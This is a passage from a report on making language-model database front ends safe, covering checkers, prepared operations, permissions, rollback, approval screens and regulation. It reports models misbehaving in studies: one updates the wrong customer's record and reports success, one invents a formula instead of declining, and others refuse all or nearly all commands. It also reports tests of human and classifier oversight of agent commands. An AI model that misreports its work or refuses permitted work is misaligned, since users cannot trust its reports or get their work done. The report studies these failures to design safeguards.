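Some abstention methods come with a statistical guarantee, for instance that at most 10% of all requests will end in a wrong answer. The software sets its threshold using past questions with known answers, and the guarantee holds on average if new questions resemble the old ones. Liu and colleagues tested such a guarantee on 508 Spider questions. They set the threshold in the usual way, counting an answer as right if its result matched the gold query's on the benchmark's database. Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models without seeing those verdicts, and put the share of wrong answers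 at 20% for one model and 17% for the other. The mathematics was sound, but the guarantee covered only agreement with the benchmark's answer key.

### When the text does not contain the answer

All of these checks assume that the request and the SQL are enough to determine the right verdict. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, examine commands for which they aren't. For example, an operator may type "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The same command is safe if the light curtain (a beam that senses when something enters a dangerous area) is clear and unsafe if something is blocking the beam.

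Consider a checker that receives only the words. If it always gives the same verdict, it is right in one state and wrong in the other. If it allows the command at random with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the beam is clear and 1 − *q* when it is blocked. Over the pair, the expected number of correct verdicts is

$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

That is one out of two whatever *q* is, and a larger model or more attempts cannot improve on it.

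Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and tested four fairly small open models on them. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both states correctly. Given the text alone, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B refused everything. The full test had more unsafe cases than safe ones, so Mistral Small looked far more accurate, with 33 of 50 verdicts right against 17 for Mistral 7B, but neither model got any pairs right. Adding the safety rules without the machine's state didn't help. The other two models occasionally got a pair right, but only because their answers to identical text varied.

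Once the models also received the state, the results were very different from one another:

| Model | Pairs right, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |

Llama still refused almost everything. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers.

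The argument holds for any checker, but the scores are weak evidence about models in general. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and no command ran on a real or simulated machine. The models had to allow or refuse each command and could not ask for more information. They received a complete and up-to-date state, which many real systems could not provide.

At the wholesaler, suppose a customer rings to cancel an order, and the model writes

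```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE order_id = 1044;
```

If the order is still in the warehouse, this is what everyone wants. If it left on a lorry an hour ago, the customer will receive goods for an order that no longer exists in the books. The request and the SQL are identical in both cases, so a reviewer that gets only those will be wrong in one of them. It could do something more useful, which is to insist on the status condition that the prepared operation `cancel_unpaid_orders` already has:

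```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_id = 1044 AND status = 'open';
```

This version is correct in both cases as long as the `status` column is accurate. The database tests the condition when it makes the change, so the order cannot ship between an earlier check and the cancellation. But if the warehouse records shipments only at the end of the day, the status will still be "open" after the lorry has left, and no check on the database can detect that the order has shipped.

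Two managers can type the same request and mean different things, for example if only one of them counts part-paid orders as unpaid. A checker that receives only the request, the schema and the SQL has to give both the same verdict. To do better, it would need more information, such as a written definition that both managers accept or an answer from the one who is asking.

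## How can a system limit what a wrong translation can do?

No checker can catch a mistake that depends on facts it doesn't have, so some wrong translations will reach the database. The wholesaler can limit the damage in advance by restricting the model to questions and operations that people have prepared, and by setting up the database to block some bad changes and make others easier to reverse.

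### Treating the model as an untrusted part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the methods of aircraft and nuclear engineering to AI. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a critical part fails rarely enough. Engineers also need to understand how the part works, and nobody understands a trained model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assume the model will sometimes fail and add a guard, separate software that checks each proposed action and can block it.

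One example is a drone that AI flies within a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it strays. A self-driving car is harder to safeguard because the backup system must locate pedestrians, which usually takes more AI. If the backup system relies on the same faulty data about the road as the car, it will not prevent the resulting collision.

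A database guard is like the drone for rules that ordinary software can check, and like the car for rules that require interpreting language. Ordinary software can read the `status` column to check that an order hasn't shipped. But to check that the manager meant to cancel that order, it would have to interpret the manager's sentence, which the model may have misinterpreted. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that when AI provides a system's main function, checking it will probably take more AI. They want such checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check, which would rule out the older reviewer models that rejected a third of correct queries.

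A guard can also work perfectly and enforce the wrong rules. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Failures have instead come from requirements that overlooked a danger, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not account for the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a guard that protects shipped orders will not protect the hospital that pays quarterly if nobody wrote a rule for quarterly payment.

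### Fixed code for the answer

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes limiting the model to helping decide which question the system answers. Fixed code then writes the query, and the database computes the result. Wu developed the idea while leading work on a sales-reporting system at Apple that ran for about two years and served staff who could not read SQL.

The design has four roles. A language model may fill the first two, but not the others. For the question "Which of last month's orders are unpaid?", they might work like this:

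| Role | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Picks out the details the user has given and leaves the rest blank | Month: November 2026. Meaning of "unpaid": blank |
| Elicitor | Asks for what is missing | "No payment at all, or not paid in full?" |
| Grounder | Finds the prepared question that fits, or reports that none does | "Which orders from [month] have [payment state]?" |
| Compiler | Turns the prepared question into SQL, always in the same way | The SQL a developer wrote for that question |

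Before the compiler runs, the system shows the completed question in ordinary English and the user confirms it. If the interpreter took "last month" to mean October, the user can see the mistake. A model may also phrase the reply afterwards, but it could misquote the figure unless ordinary software inserts it. Wu's system produced its replies by filling in a template.

If no prepared question fits, the system declines and suggests questions it can answer. It doesn't need the confidence scores that abstention methods use, because it can't express a request outside its list.

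The design can also detect some questions that have no single right answer. At Apple, a shop could belong to two classes, so adding up sales for both would count some shops twice. When a user asked for both, the system prompted them to query one class at a time. A model writing its own SQL might have returned a believable total without mentioning the overlap.

Wu traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Ana-Maria Popescu, Oren Etzioni and Henry Kautz. They defined a class of "semantically tractable" questions, which a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly, and had their system refuse all others. In Wu's design, the list of prepared questions replaces that definition, so correctness depends on whoever wrote the list. If a developer at the wholesaler forgets that some payments have no order number, the prepared query will return nothing every month until the developer fixes it, which only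 has to be done once.

### What refusing costs

Apple's list grew to a few thousand question templates. The first few hundred covered most of what people asked, but someone who knew the data had to write each template. The confirmation step also slows down users who know exactly what to ask for.

Wu recommends the design only when users can't check the query, their questions follow a few recurring patterns, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. Monthly reports on unpaid orders meet all three conditions. An analyst investigating why napkin sales fell in spring would do better with free-form SQL, because each question depends on the last answer and the analyst can read the query.

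Wu deliberately gives no figures for accuracy, speed or use, so nobody can tell how much coverage the system lost or how many errors it avoided. The team also never recorded how often the system answered directly, asked for more details or declined. Wu's central claim, that visible refusals are better than unnoticed wrong answers, is untested.

The team later moved to an agent that looks up names and dates with tools and then writes its own SQL, and this move counts somewhat against the original design. Wu argues that the agent kept the important properties, because the database still does the arithmetic and the tool calls leave a record. However, the database does the arithmetic whenever a model writes SQL, and Wu's own comparison lists a fluent wrong answer as the agent's typical failure. The agent covers more questions but no longer guarantees a refusal when it has no sound answer.

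### Shared definitions

A semantic layer, a maintained set of business definitions that every query must use, is less restrictive. The wholesaler might define an unpaid order as an open order whose 30 days to pay have run out and whose cleared payments are less than its total. The model can still write many different queries, but they should all use that definition of "unpaid".

In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested whether showing the model such definitions is enough or whether software should also enforce them. GROUND gives the model the definitions and the rules about which records the user may see, then checks the SQL for forbidden joins, missing filters and similar faults. If it finds any, it sends the model a list of them and lets the model try again up to three times.

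All four versions in the main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. One set of questions was about invented car-dealer data and the other about real American vehicle-safety records:

| What the model had | Correct values, car dealers | Correct values, vehicle safety |
|---|---|---|
| The schema | 0% | 65% |
| Selected parts of the schema | 0% | 62% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% |
| GROUND | 95% | 100% |

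The zeros are less striking than they look because the expected answers followed rules that the schema did not mention, such as counting only closed orders and active dealers. Only GROUND was told which dealers each user could see, so it had an advantage even over the version with definitions.

Most of that advantage came from the extra information. On the car-dealer data, GROUND got 78 of 82 answers right and the version with definitions got 41, a difference of 37. GROUND's checks led to a revision on only 9 questions, so they can explain at most 9 of the 37. Pillai reported that GROUND never broke an access rule, but measured this with GROUND's own checks. The vehicle-safety result is more convincing because Pillai wrote the expected queries by hand.

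Pillai also wrote 40 harder questions, many of them about measures the layer didn't define. When asked for a "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8 should have declined, but it invented a formula in all three runs. With the weaker Llama 3.3, GROUND again had no access violations, but only 25% of the values were right, compared with 32% for the versions that had only the schema. On the car-dealer questions, GROUND used five times as much text as the plainest version and took about 30% longer.

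### Prepared operations

Prepared operations can have typed parameters, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or an order number. Bogliolo compared such operations with free SQL on 17 tasks, using a film-rental database and four small open models. The models scored an average of 0.94 with five operations designed around the shop's work, such as summarising a customer's account, and 0.67 with free SQL.

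A cruder set of operations, which mostly searched single tables, scored only 0.61. The models still had to combine the results themselves, which involved much of the difficulty of writing SQL without its flexibility. For the wholesaler, a single `cancel_unpaid_orders` operation should therefore work better than separate operations for finding orders, finding payments and changing a status.

These models are much smaller than the ones most companies would use, and larger models might gain less. The better operations also suited the tasks well, so the scores provide little evidence about requests that no operation covers. Bogliolo expects prepared operations to handle about 95% of routine requests, but this is a rule of thumb.

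Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, add more checks to each operation. In their system for managing business clients, each operation has a contract that lists its inputs, what makes them valid, who may use the operation and which part of the application carries it out. The system shows the model only the operations the current user may perform.

The system attempted 25 tasks using GPT-4o-mini. With every check on, it completed 23 and made no harmful changes. With permission filtering, validation and confirmation turned off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong client's records. Both versions used the same prepared operations, so the test does not show how those operations compare with letting the model write its own SQL.

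Some of the checks also helped the model finish its tasks. When the model tried to create a client without an email address or phone number, the full system reported which fields were missing, and the model asked the user for them. The other version reported only that it had failed to create the client, and the model guessed values until its third attempt worked. But Sohail and Haider ran each task only once per version, and a gap of 23 to 17 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

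### The right operation on the wrong customer

One task was "Update John's phone number", in a database with three clients called John. Without the checks, the model picked the wrong one, updated that record and reported success. The application accepted the change because the user had permission to make it and the phone number was valid. The full system listed all three Johns and waited for an answer.

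The system prompted the user for clarification in three of the four ambiguous cases. It also goes ahead without clarification when a search finds exactly one John, even if the user meant someone recorded as "Jon".

Amounts can go wrong in the same way. Bell & Sons paid 300.00 for order 1042, which was for 20 boxes of paper cups at 15.00 each. Suppose two boxes arrive crushed and the manager asks for a refund of 30.00, but the model calls

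```text
refund_order(order_id = 1042, amount = 300.00)
```

The order exists, and the amount is positive and no more than the customer paid. The front end refunds the whole order.

A narrower operation could take the product and the number of damaged boxes, then calculate the refund from `order_lines`. The model could still enter 20 boxes instead of 2, but it could no longer make up the refund amount. The operation could also require the customer's name and run only if the name matched the order number. That would catch an error in either the name or the number, but not a case where the model had found the wrong order and copied both from it.

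### Permissions, limits and constraints

The database can enforce its own limits, no matter who or what writes the SQL. In the larger version of the November data, for example, the manager wants to cancel the 40 orders with no payment, but the model writes a statement that would cancel all 75, including those with a part-payment or an uncleared transfer.

Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the permissions its job requires. An administrator could set up the front end's account like this:

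```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders, order_lines, payments TO front_end;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO front_end;
```

If the account has no other permissions, it can read the three tables and change an order's status. It cannot delete orders or alter payments, but it can still cancel all 75 orders. The administrator could instead allow it to change records only through prepared operations such as `cancel_unpaid_orders`.

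Many databases can also restrict an account to certain rows. Then the manager of one depot could not cancel the other depot's orders, even if the model's query left out the depot filter. This works only if the database can identify the user. Front ends often use one shared account for everybody, so they have to pass each user's identity to the database reliably.

Read-only access prevents changes, but as Bogliolo points out, a model can still copy large amounts of data or run a query heavy enough to slow the database for everyone else.

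A row limit catches unusually large changes. If the wholesaler rarely cancels more than 50 orders at once, ordinary software can count the affected rows before the commit and roll back any larger change. This would block the 75 cancellations but allow the intended 40. The count has to cover the whole request, or the model could exceed the limit by cancelling orders in batches. Capping the statement at 50 rows would be worse, because it would cancel an arbitrary 50 of the 75 orders. A count of zero should also trigger a warning, since a payment with no order number can make the statement match nothing.

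Row limits can't catch a small mistake, but a constraint can if it describes the right rule. Suppose the wholesaler decides that nobody may cancel an order with a payment recorded against it. A simple constraint usually checks one row of one table, so this rule needs a trigger, which is code that the database runs when a record changes. All 35 wrongly selected orders have an entry in `payments`, so the trigger would reject the whole statement, including the 40 correct cancellations, and the manager would get an error message.

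The same trigger would block a manager who meant to cancel part-paid orders. The wholesaler might accept that, since somebody has to decide what happens to the customers' money anyway.

### Trying a change before the commit

Software can also run a change, record its effects and then discard it. With the small sample tables, a trial of the manager's request looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
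SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01'
  AND order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM payments)
RETURNING order_id, customer;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database returns order 1044 from Harbour Café and then restores the order's previous status. Software outside the model has to begin and end the transaction, because if the model could include its own `COMMIT`, it could make the trial permanent.

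If the transaction stayed open until the manager replied, the database would keep the changed rows locked, and the warehouse could not mark order 1044 as shipped in the meantime. It is better to roll back at once and run the statement again later, but the data may have changed by then. The second run should therefore keep the original conditions and add the order numbers from the trial, here `AND order_id IN (1044)`, so that it cancels only orders from the trial that still qualify.

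The wholesaler could also run the change on a separate copy of the database, where even a committed change doesn't affect the live records. This suits longer tests, but a copy made last night won't include this morning's payments, and staff must be able to tell which database they are using.

### Checking edits to railway data

Railway engineers are considering a more ambitious version of this check. Europe's train control system, ETCS, depends on large amounts of track data, such as speed limits and the positions of the transponders (balises) that send information to passing trains. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. French investigators later recommended using testing and formal proof to check such data.

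*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes work at the French company CLEARSY, where engineers write rules for ETCS data in a notation based on sets and logic. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart on a stretch of track. A program called a solver checks a rule against the data in about ten seconds and lists any violations.

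In the proposed system, an engineer would ask for a change in ordinary language and a model would suggest an edit. The solver would then check every rule the edit affects, and the engineer would confirm the edit before the commit. CLEARSY has built the rule checker, for which Claude drafted the rules under human review, but it has not built the editing system.

In a test on data with planted errors, the solver applied 42 rules. Seven detected violations, all of them planted, 28 passed, and the other seven had nothing to check. The solver reports rules with nothing to check separately from passes, and the wholesaler could usefully do the same. The one documented case in which CLEARSY's tools rejected data written by Claude is weaker evidence. The simulator did not load a file because two checksums were missing, which shows little about whether the tools would catch a dangerous speed limit.

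Of the 147 rules that CLEARSY took from the railway standards, the solver can check only 43 from the track data, and the team has so far written 22 of those. Lecomte and Germain warn that the solver cannot stop an error that no rule covers, and that a wrong rule lets errors through. Even with a complete set of correct rules, the solver would accept an edit that breaks no rule but changes the wrong stretch of track.

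The railway can draw on published standards and reuse the same rules on every new line. The wholesaler would have to write its own rules and update them whenever its payment terms changed, but it would probably need far fewer.

### Undoing a change after the commit

People often notice a mistake only after the commit. Gyawali and colleagues considered two ways to let users undo changes in their design for a plain-language command shell. The shell could keep changes separate until the user accepts them, but then other programs can't see the changes, and the user can't undo them after accepting. Their preferred method is to apply changes immediately and save the old versions, so that the user can undo a change much later. They have not tested how well people recover from mistakes with this design.

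The wholesaler could do something similar to either. For a delayed commit, the front end could mark orders as "due for cancellation" and have another program cancel them at six o'clock unless somebody objects. To keep old versions, the database could record every status change in a table called `status_history`. If the cancellation was request 812, this statement would reverse it:

```sql
UPDATE orders AS o
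SET status = h.old_status
FROM status_history AS h
WHERE h.request_id = 812
  AND h.order_id = o.order_id
  AND o.status = h.new_status;
```

The last condition skips orders whose status somebody has since changed. Gyawali and colleagues propose a similar check with version numbers, but point out that some conflicts are harder to detect. For example, the statement can reopen an order for paper cups even though the warehouse has since sold the cups to someone else.

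Backups are a cruder remedy. If the front end cancels the orders at ten and someone notices at three, restoring the whole database to its state just before the cancellation would also erase five hours of new orders and payments. It is usually better to restore the backup as a separate database and copy back only the affected statuses. The front end's account should have no access to the backups, so that the same mistake cannot destroy both the data and the backups.

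Rollback only covers changes in the database, and most of the harm from a wrong cancellation may be elsewhere:

| Effect | Before the commit | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | Roll back | Restore it from the history |
| Reserved stock | Roll back | Reserve it again, if it is still there |
| Email to the customer | Don't send it yet | Send a correction |
| Refund | Don't pay it yet | Ask for the money back |

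The remedies in the last column for emails and refunds are compensating actions, new steps meant to make up for something nobody can reverse. They may not fully work. For example, a customer who gets a mistaken cancellation email may have ordered elsewhere before the correction arrives.

To avoid sending emails too early, the front end can add each one to a table of waiting messages in the same transaction as the cancellation. If the transaction rolls back, the message disappears with it. A separate program sends the messages after the commit, perhaps an hour later, which gives staff time to stop them. Refunds can wait in a queue too, but once the bank has paid one out, the wholesaler depends on the customer to return the money.

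## What should a person approve, and what should they be shown?

A mistake is easiest to correct before the bank has paid a refund or a customer has read an email, so many front ends ask someone to confirm a change before making it. Edgar F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind these databases, proposed a similar step in *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User* (1974). His system would discuss a question with the user in English and run the query only once the user was satisfied with its interpretation. As jpmonteiro notes in *Codd's Dream*, Codd also thought designers should not assume that people remember anything from their last session. A confirmation should therefore make sense to a manager who cancels orders once a month and has forgotten how the system interpreted "unpaid" last time.

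Four years later, Shneiderman, in *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions*, identified feedback as the central problem, since users need to find out whether the operation they invoked matches what they intended. He also warned that a system that accepts English can create an illusion of unlimited intelligence, which discourages careful thinking. In his small experiment, people asked about as many valid questions in English as in an artificial query language, but they asked significantly more questions that the database could not answer when using English.

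### Restating the request or the SQL

In the larger version of the November data, 40 orders have no payment, 25 are part-paid and 10 have a bank transfer that has not cleared. The manager wants to cancel only the 40. The model writes SQL that would cancel all 75, then shows the message "I will cancel all November orders that are still unpaid. Continue?" The manager agrees because the message accurately restates the request, but nobody has compared the message with the SQL.

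The front end could instead describe the SQL by fixed rules, as the tools of Tian and colleagues do. It might produce:

> Set the status to "cancelled" for every order dated from 1 November 2026 up to, but not including, 1 December 2026, whose cleared payments add up to less than the order total.

*DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (2009) recommends this kind of translation for insertions, deletions and updates as well as queries, especially when the conditions are complicated. One difficulty is that the same SQL can be written in many equivalent ways, and the software has to find a natural word order for each. CO-OP, an early question-answering system, showed users a paraphrase of their question before it looked up the answer. In *Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information*, McKeown described the component that wrote these paraphrases and stressed that a paraphrase should differ meaningfully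 from the question. If it only repeats the user's phrases, the user can't check how the system interpreted them.

Fixed rules can still produce a misleading sentence. A simple rule would describe the `BETWEEN` condition that misses most of 30 November as "between 1 and 30 November". It would describe the `NOT IN` condition that fails when a payment has no order number as "orders with no entry in payments", which sounds right. The developer can write better rules for these two cases. For other cases, the manager needs to see which orders the statement would change.

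Restatements also take effort to read. In *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983), Thompson, Ross and colleagues reported that users had trouble comparing restatements with their own wording and often had trouble choosing between several paraphrases. Their system had users build sentences, such as "Delete parts whose part status is between 10 and 20", from menus instead of typing them. The menus offered only words the system could handle at that point. If the finished sentence was ambiguous, the system displayed it twice with different indentation instead of rewording it.

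The wholesaler could use a menu for only the ambiguous word. Before preparing the cancellation, the front end could offer "no payment recorded (40 orders)", "not paid in full (65)" and "no full payment cleared (75)". A manager can click "Continue" without thinking, but has to consider at least briefly how these options differ to choose one.

### An approval screen for the cancellation

Suppose the front end did not ask and has prepared the cancellation of all 75 orders. It has already run the statement as a trial and rolled it back, so ordinary software can fill in this screen from the results:

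```text
CANCEL 75 ORDERS                          Database: LIVE

Orders dated     1 to 30 November 2026, both depots
"Unpaid" means   cleared payments are less than the order total

No payment recorded              40 orders     12,600.00
Part-paid                        25 orders      9,850.00
Full payment not yet cleared     10 orders      6,300.00
Total                            75 orders     28,750.00
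Last month's cancellations       38 orders     11,900.00

Close calls      Lakeside Hotel, 0.40 short of the total: INCLUDED
                 Mill Bakery, ordered 30 Nov at 23:52: INCLUDED
                 Hill Street Deli, ordered 1 Dec at 00:07: LEFT OUT

Sample           5 orders chosen at random        [See all 75]

Undo             Possible until 18:00, when customers get an email.
                 The warehouse can resell the stock immediately.

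[Cancel 75 orders]   [Change "unpaid"]   [Leave orders open]
```

Each item can expose some errors and will miss others:

| Item | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | A missing condition, or one that matches nothing | The wrong orders in roughly the right number |
| Total value | A few large orders that do not belong | Many small ones |
| Dates and depots | A misreading of "last month", a filter left over from an earlier question | Errors in the payment condition |
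| Definition of "unpaid" | A meaning the manager did not intend | SQL that does not follow the definition |
| Close calls | A date or amount limit in the wrong place | Exceptions far from any limit |
| Random sample | An error that affects many of the orders | A single exception |
| Database name | A belief that this is the test copy | Any error in the choice of orders |
| Undo | A belief that a mistake would be easy to reverse | Whether there is a mistake |

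The count is useful only if the manager knows roughly what to expect, so the screen includes last month's 38 cancellations, which make 75 look high. The breakdown is even more useful because it puts the 35 orders with some payment on their own lines.

A random sample of five orders would include at least one of those 35 about 96% of the time. If the manager then corrects the definition, and one of the remaining 40 orders belongs to the hospital that pays quarterly, a random sample of five would include that order only one time in eight. If the database records payment terms, the screen should list customers with unusual terms separately. Otherwise, the manager needs to see the full list of 40 names, which takes only a minute to read.

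Software can find borderline orders by slightly loosening or tightening each condition and listing the orders that enter or leave the group. It should also get the database name shown on the screen from the connection itself. If the model supplied the name, a model that had mistaken the live database for the copy would show the wrong one.

Button labels also need to be clear. Van Dam's *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a "Cancel" button in an online checkout, which could abandon the purchase or merely close a pop-up. The label would be even more confusing on a screen for cancelling orders. Van Dam also recommends connecting assistants closely to an application's own screens so that people get immediate visual feedback. The wholesaler's front end could open the normal order list with 75 rows already ticked,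 and the manager could untick the hospital.

### How closely do people read approval prompts?

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

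According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

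An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In this test, adding human approval after the classifier would have stopped only six more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also sells the tool and published the results to support its decision to drop most prompts. It gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test. More importantly for databases, the planted commands were obviously dangerous. Cancelling 75 orders instead of 40 looks like normal work, and an automatic check would have no obvious reason to block it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

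Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections probably express a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, a plan gives people something to disagree with. The wholesaler would do better with one screen for the whole cancellation than with 75 prompts or a prompt for every SQL statement.

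People also switch off permission prompts when they get too many. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Hospitals have dealt for decades with clinicians dismissing warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. The design and accuracy of a warning also affect whether people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that web browser users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and about a tenth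 of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites.

### When is it worth asking?

A prompt is worth showing if the loss it prevents is greater than the time it takes. Write *p* for the chance that the change is wrong, *d* for the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* for the loss if nobody does, and *c* for the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The front end should ask when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

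Suppose 5% of changes are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those. A wrong delivery note on an open order costs the wholesaler about 4.00 to fix, so asking for approval saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 4.00, or 0.10 on average, which is less than the cost of reading the request. Wrongly cancelling a large batch of orders might cost 3,000.00, so asking for approval saves 75.00 on average and justifies several minutes of a manager's time. If a proper review costs 5.00, it saves money on average only when a mistake would cost more than 200.00.

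Being able to undo a batch lowers *L* only if someone notices the mistake in time. If undoing the batch costs 100.00 and staff notice in time in 60% of cases, the expected loss is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 3,000, or 1,260.00. For a refund, *L* is the amount customers do not return.

The calculation so far treats *d* as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. With their figures, a prompt for the large cancellation saves 25.50 if it comes early and 7.50 if it comes after 50 others. If those 50 prompts were all about delivery notes, they would save 1.70 in total and reduce the saving from the cancellation prompt by 18.00. The rates come from a test with programmers and may be quite different for a sales manager, but the same trade-off applies wherever attention falls with repetition.

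The chance of error, *p*, also varies between requests. It is higher when several attempts at the SQL conflict, or when a word has two definitions that select different orders, so a question is more worthwhile in those cases. The front end can prompt the user about that word and accept the rest of the request without a question.

### A second person and an independent record

Long before language models, firms assumed that clerks make mistakes and that a few steal. One remedy is to require a second person's approval. Another is separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that nobody can complete it alone. At the wholesaler, a sales clerk might request a refund, someone in accounts might release the money, and a third person might check the bank statement.

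A second approver helps most when they know something the first doesn't. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. But if both just read the sentence "Cancel last month's unpaid orders", they will tend to miss the same errors. Instead, the sales manager could check the customers and an accounts clerk could check the payments.

A chat front end can remove this protection by accident. If it works through one shared account that can both create and release refunds, a clerk can do both by typing two sentences. The software has to check the person's own permissions for each step and require approval from a different login. A reviewer model does not count as the second person because it has no independent knowledge of what the customer returned and the firm cannot hold it responsible.

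Reconciliation means comparing records from different sources. In the refund for two crushed boxes, the model entered 300.00 instead of 30.00. The database and the bank statement both show 300.00, so they agree. The mistake appears only when someone compares them with the warehouse's note that two boxes came back. The front end must not be able to change that note, or one wrong instruction could alter both the note and the refund record.

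For cancellations, a useful daily check is a list of cancelled orders for which the customer has paid something. The list would contain all 35 wrongly cancelled orders. If the check runs before the emails go out at six o'clock, the wholesaler can still reverse those cancellations without the customers hearing about them.

Firms can also check a random sample of changes afterwards. If 1% of changes are wrong, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability

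$$1 - 0.99^n$$

It takes 299 changes to make that 95%. Reviewing a sample gives an estimate of how often mistakes happen, though it cannot prevent the ones it finds. Reviewers also have more time to be thorough when no one is waiting for them.

### When one person can make thousands of changes

Typing speed used to limit how much damage a clerk could do in an afternoon. With a chat front end, one person can change thousands of records in that time, and the checks have to cover the same volume. If the wholesaler's staff make 5,000 changes a week and an approver spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take almost 42 hours a week, and nobody could stay attentive for that long.

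People therefore have to approve larger units, such as a batch, a definition or a prepared operation, and then look at exceptions. The railway project that Lecomte and Germain describe works partly this way. People review how each clause of the standard becomes a rule, and later review the violations the solver reports before engineers act on them. At the wholesaler, the accounts department could approve the definition of "unpaid" once and then see only batches that are unusually large or include a paying customer.

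Approving larger units also makes each approval matter more. A wrong definition of "unpaid" affects every cancellation until someone corrects it, so the person approving a definition should first see what it would have cancelled in several past months.

Limits need to cover a person's total activity, too. If batches of more than 50 orders require a second approver, two requests for 40 orders each would avoid the rule, perhaps by accident. The front end should count each person's changes per day. For each request, it should also record the requester, the SQL, the affected rows and the approver.

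Sampling has to change as well, because mistakes now come in clusters. Suppose 35 of 10,000 changes are wrong and all come from one request. A random sample of 300 changes has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of them. When reviewers find one, they should examine the whole request, since the other 34 are in it. If the changes came from 200 requests and reviewers sampled 30 of those instead, they would have only a 15% chance of picking the faulty one. Sampling individual changes gives large requests more weight, which is usually what a firm wants, but small requests with expensive consequences, such as refunds, need a separate sample.

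### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though training did not fully protect the doctors in the diagnosis experiment from it.

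Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, with exceptions for some police and border work.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

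The areas in Annex III include education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits and critical infrastructure, according to INNOQ's summary, *Annex III*. Whether a front end is high-risk depends on its intended use, not on how it translates requests. A tool for cancelling a café's order for paper cups is not on the list, but the same software could be high-risk if its provider intended it to help choose which employees to promote or dismiss. In the European Commission's employment examples, a system is high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. In its health service examples, evaluating whether someone is eligible for a screening is high-risk, while identifying people who may need preventive care can fall outside that category.

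US rules on internal financial controls focus on a company's accounts rather than its technology. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to companies that report to the US securities regulator, mostly those with publicly traded shares or bonds. Their controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions have management's authorisation and that records are good enough to prepare financial statements. They must also reconcile recorded assets with actual ones at reasonable intervals. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and for larger companies an outside auditor must report on them too.

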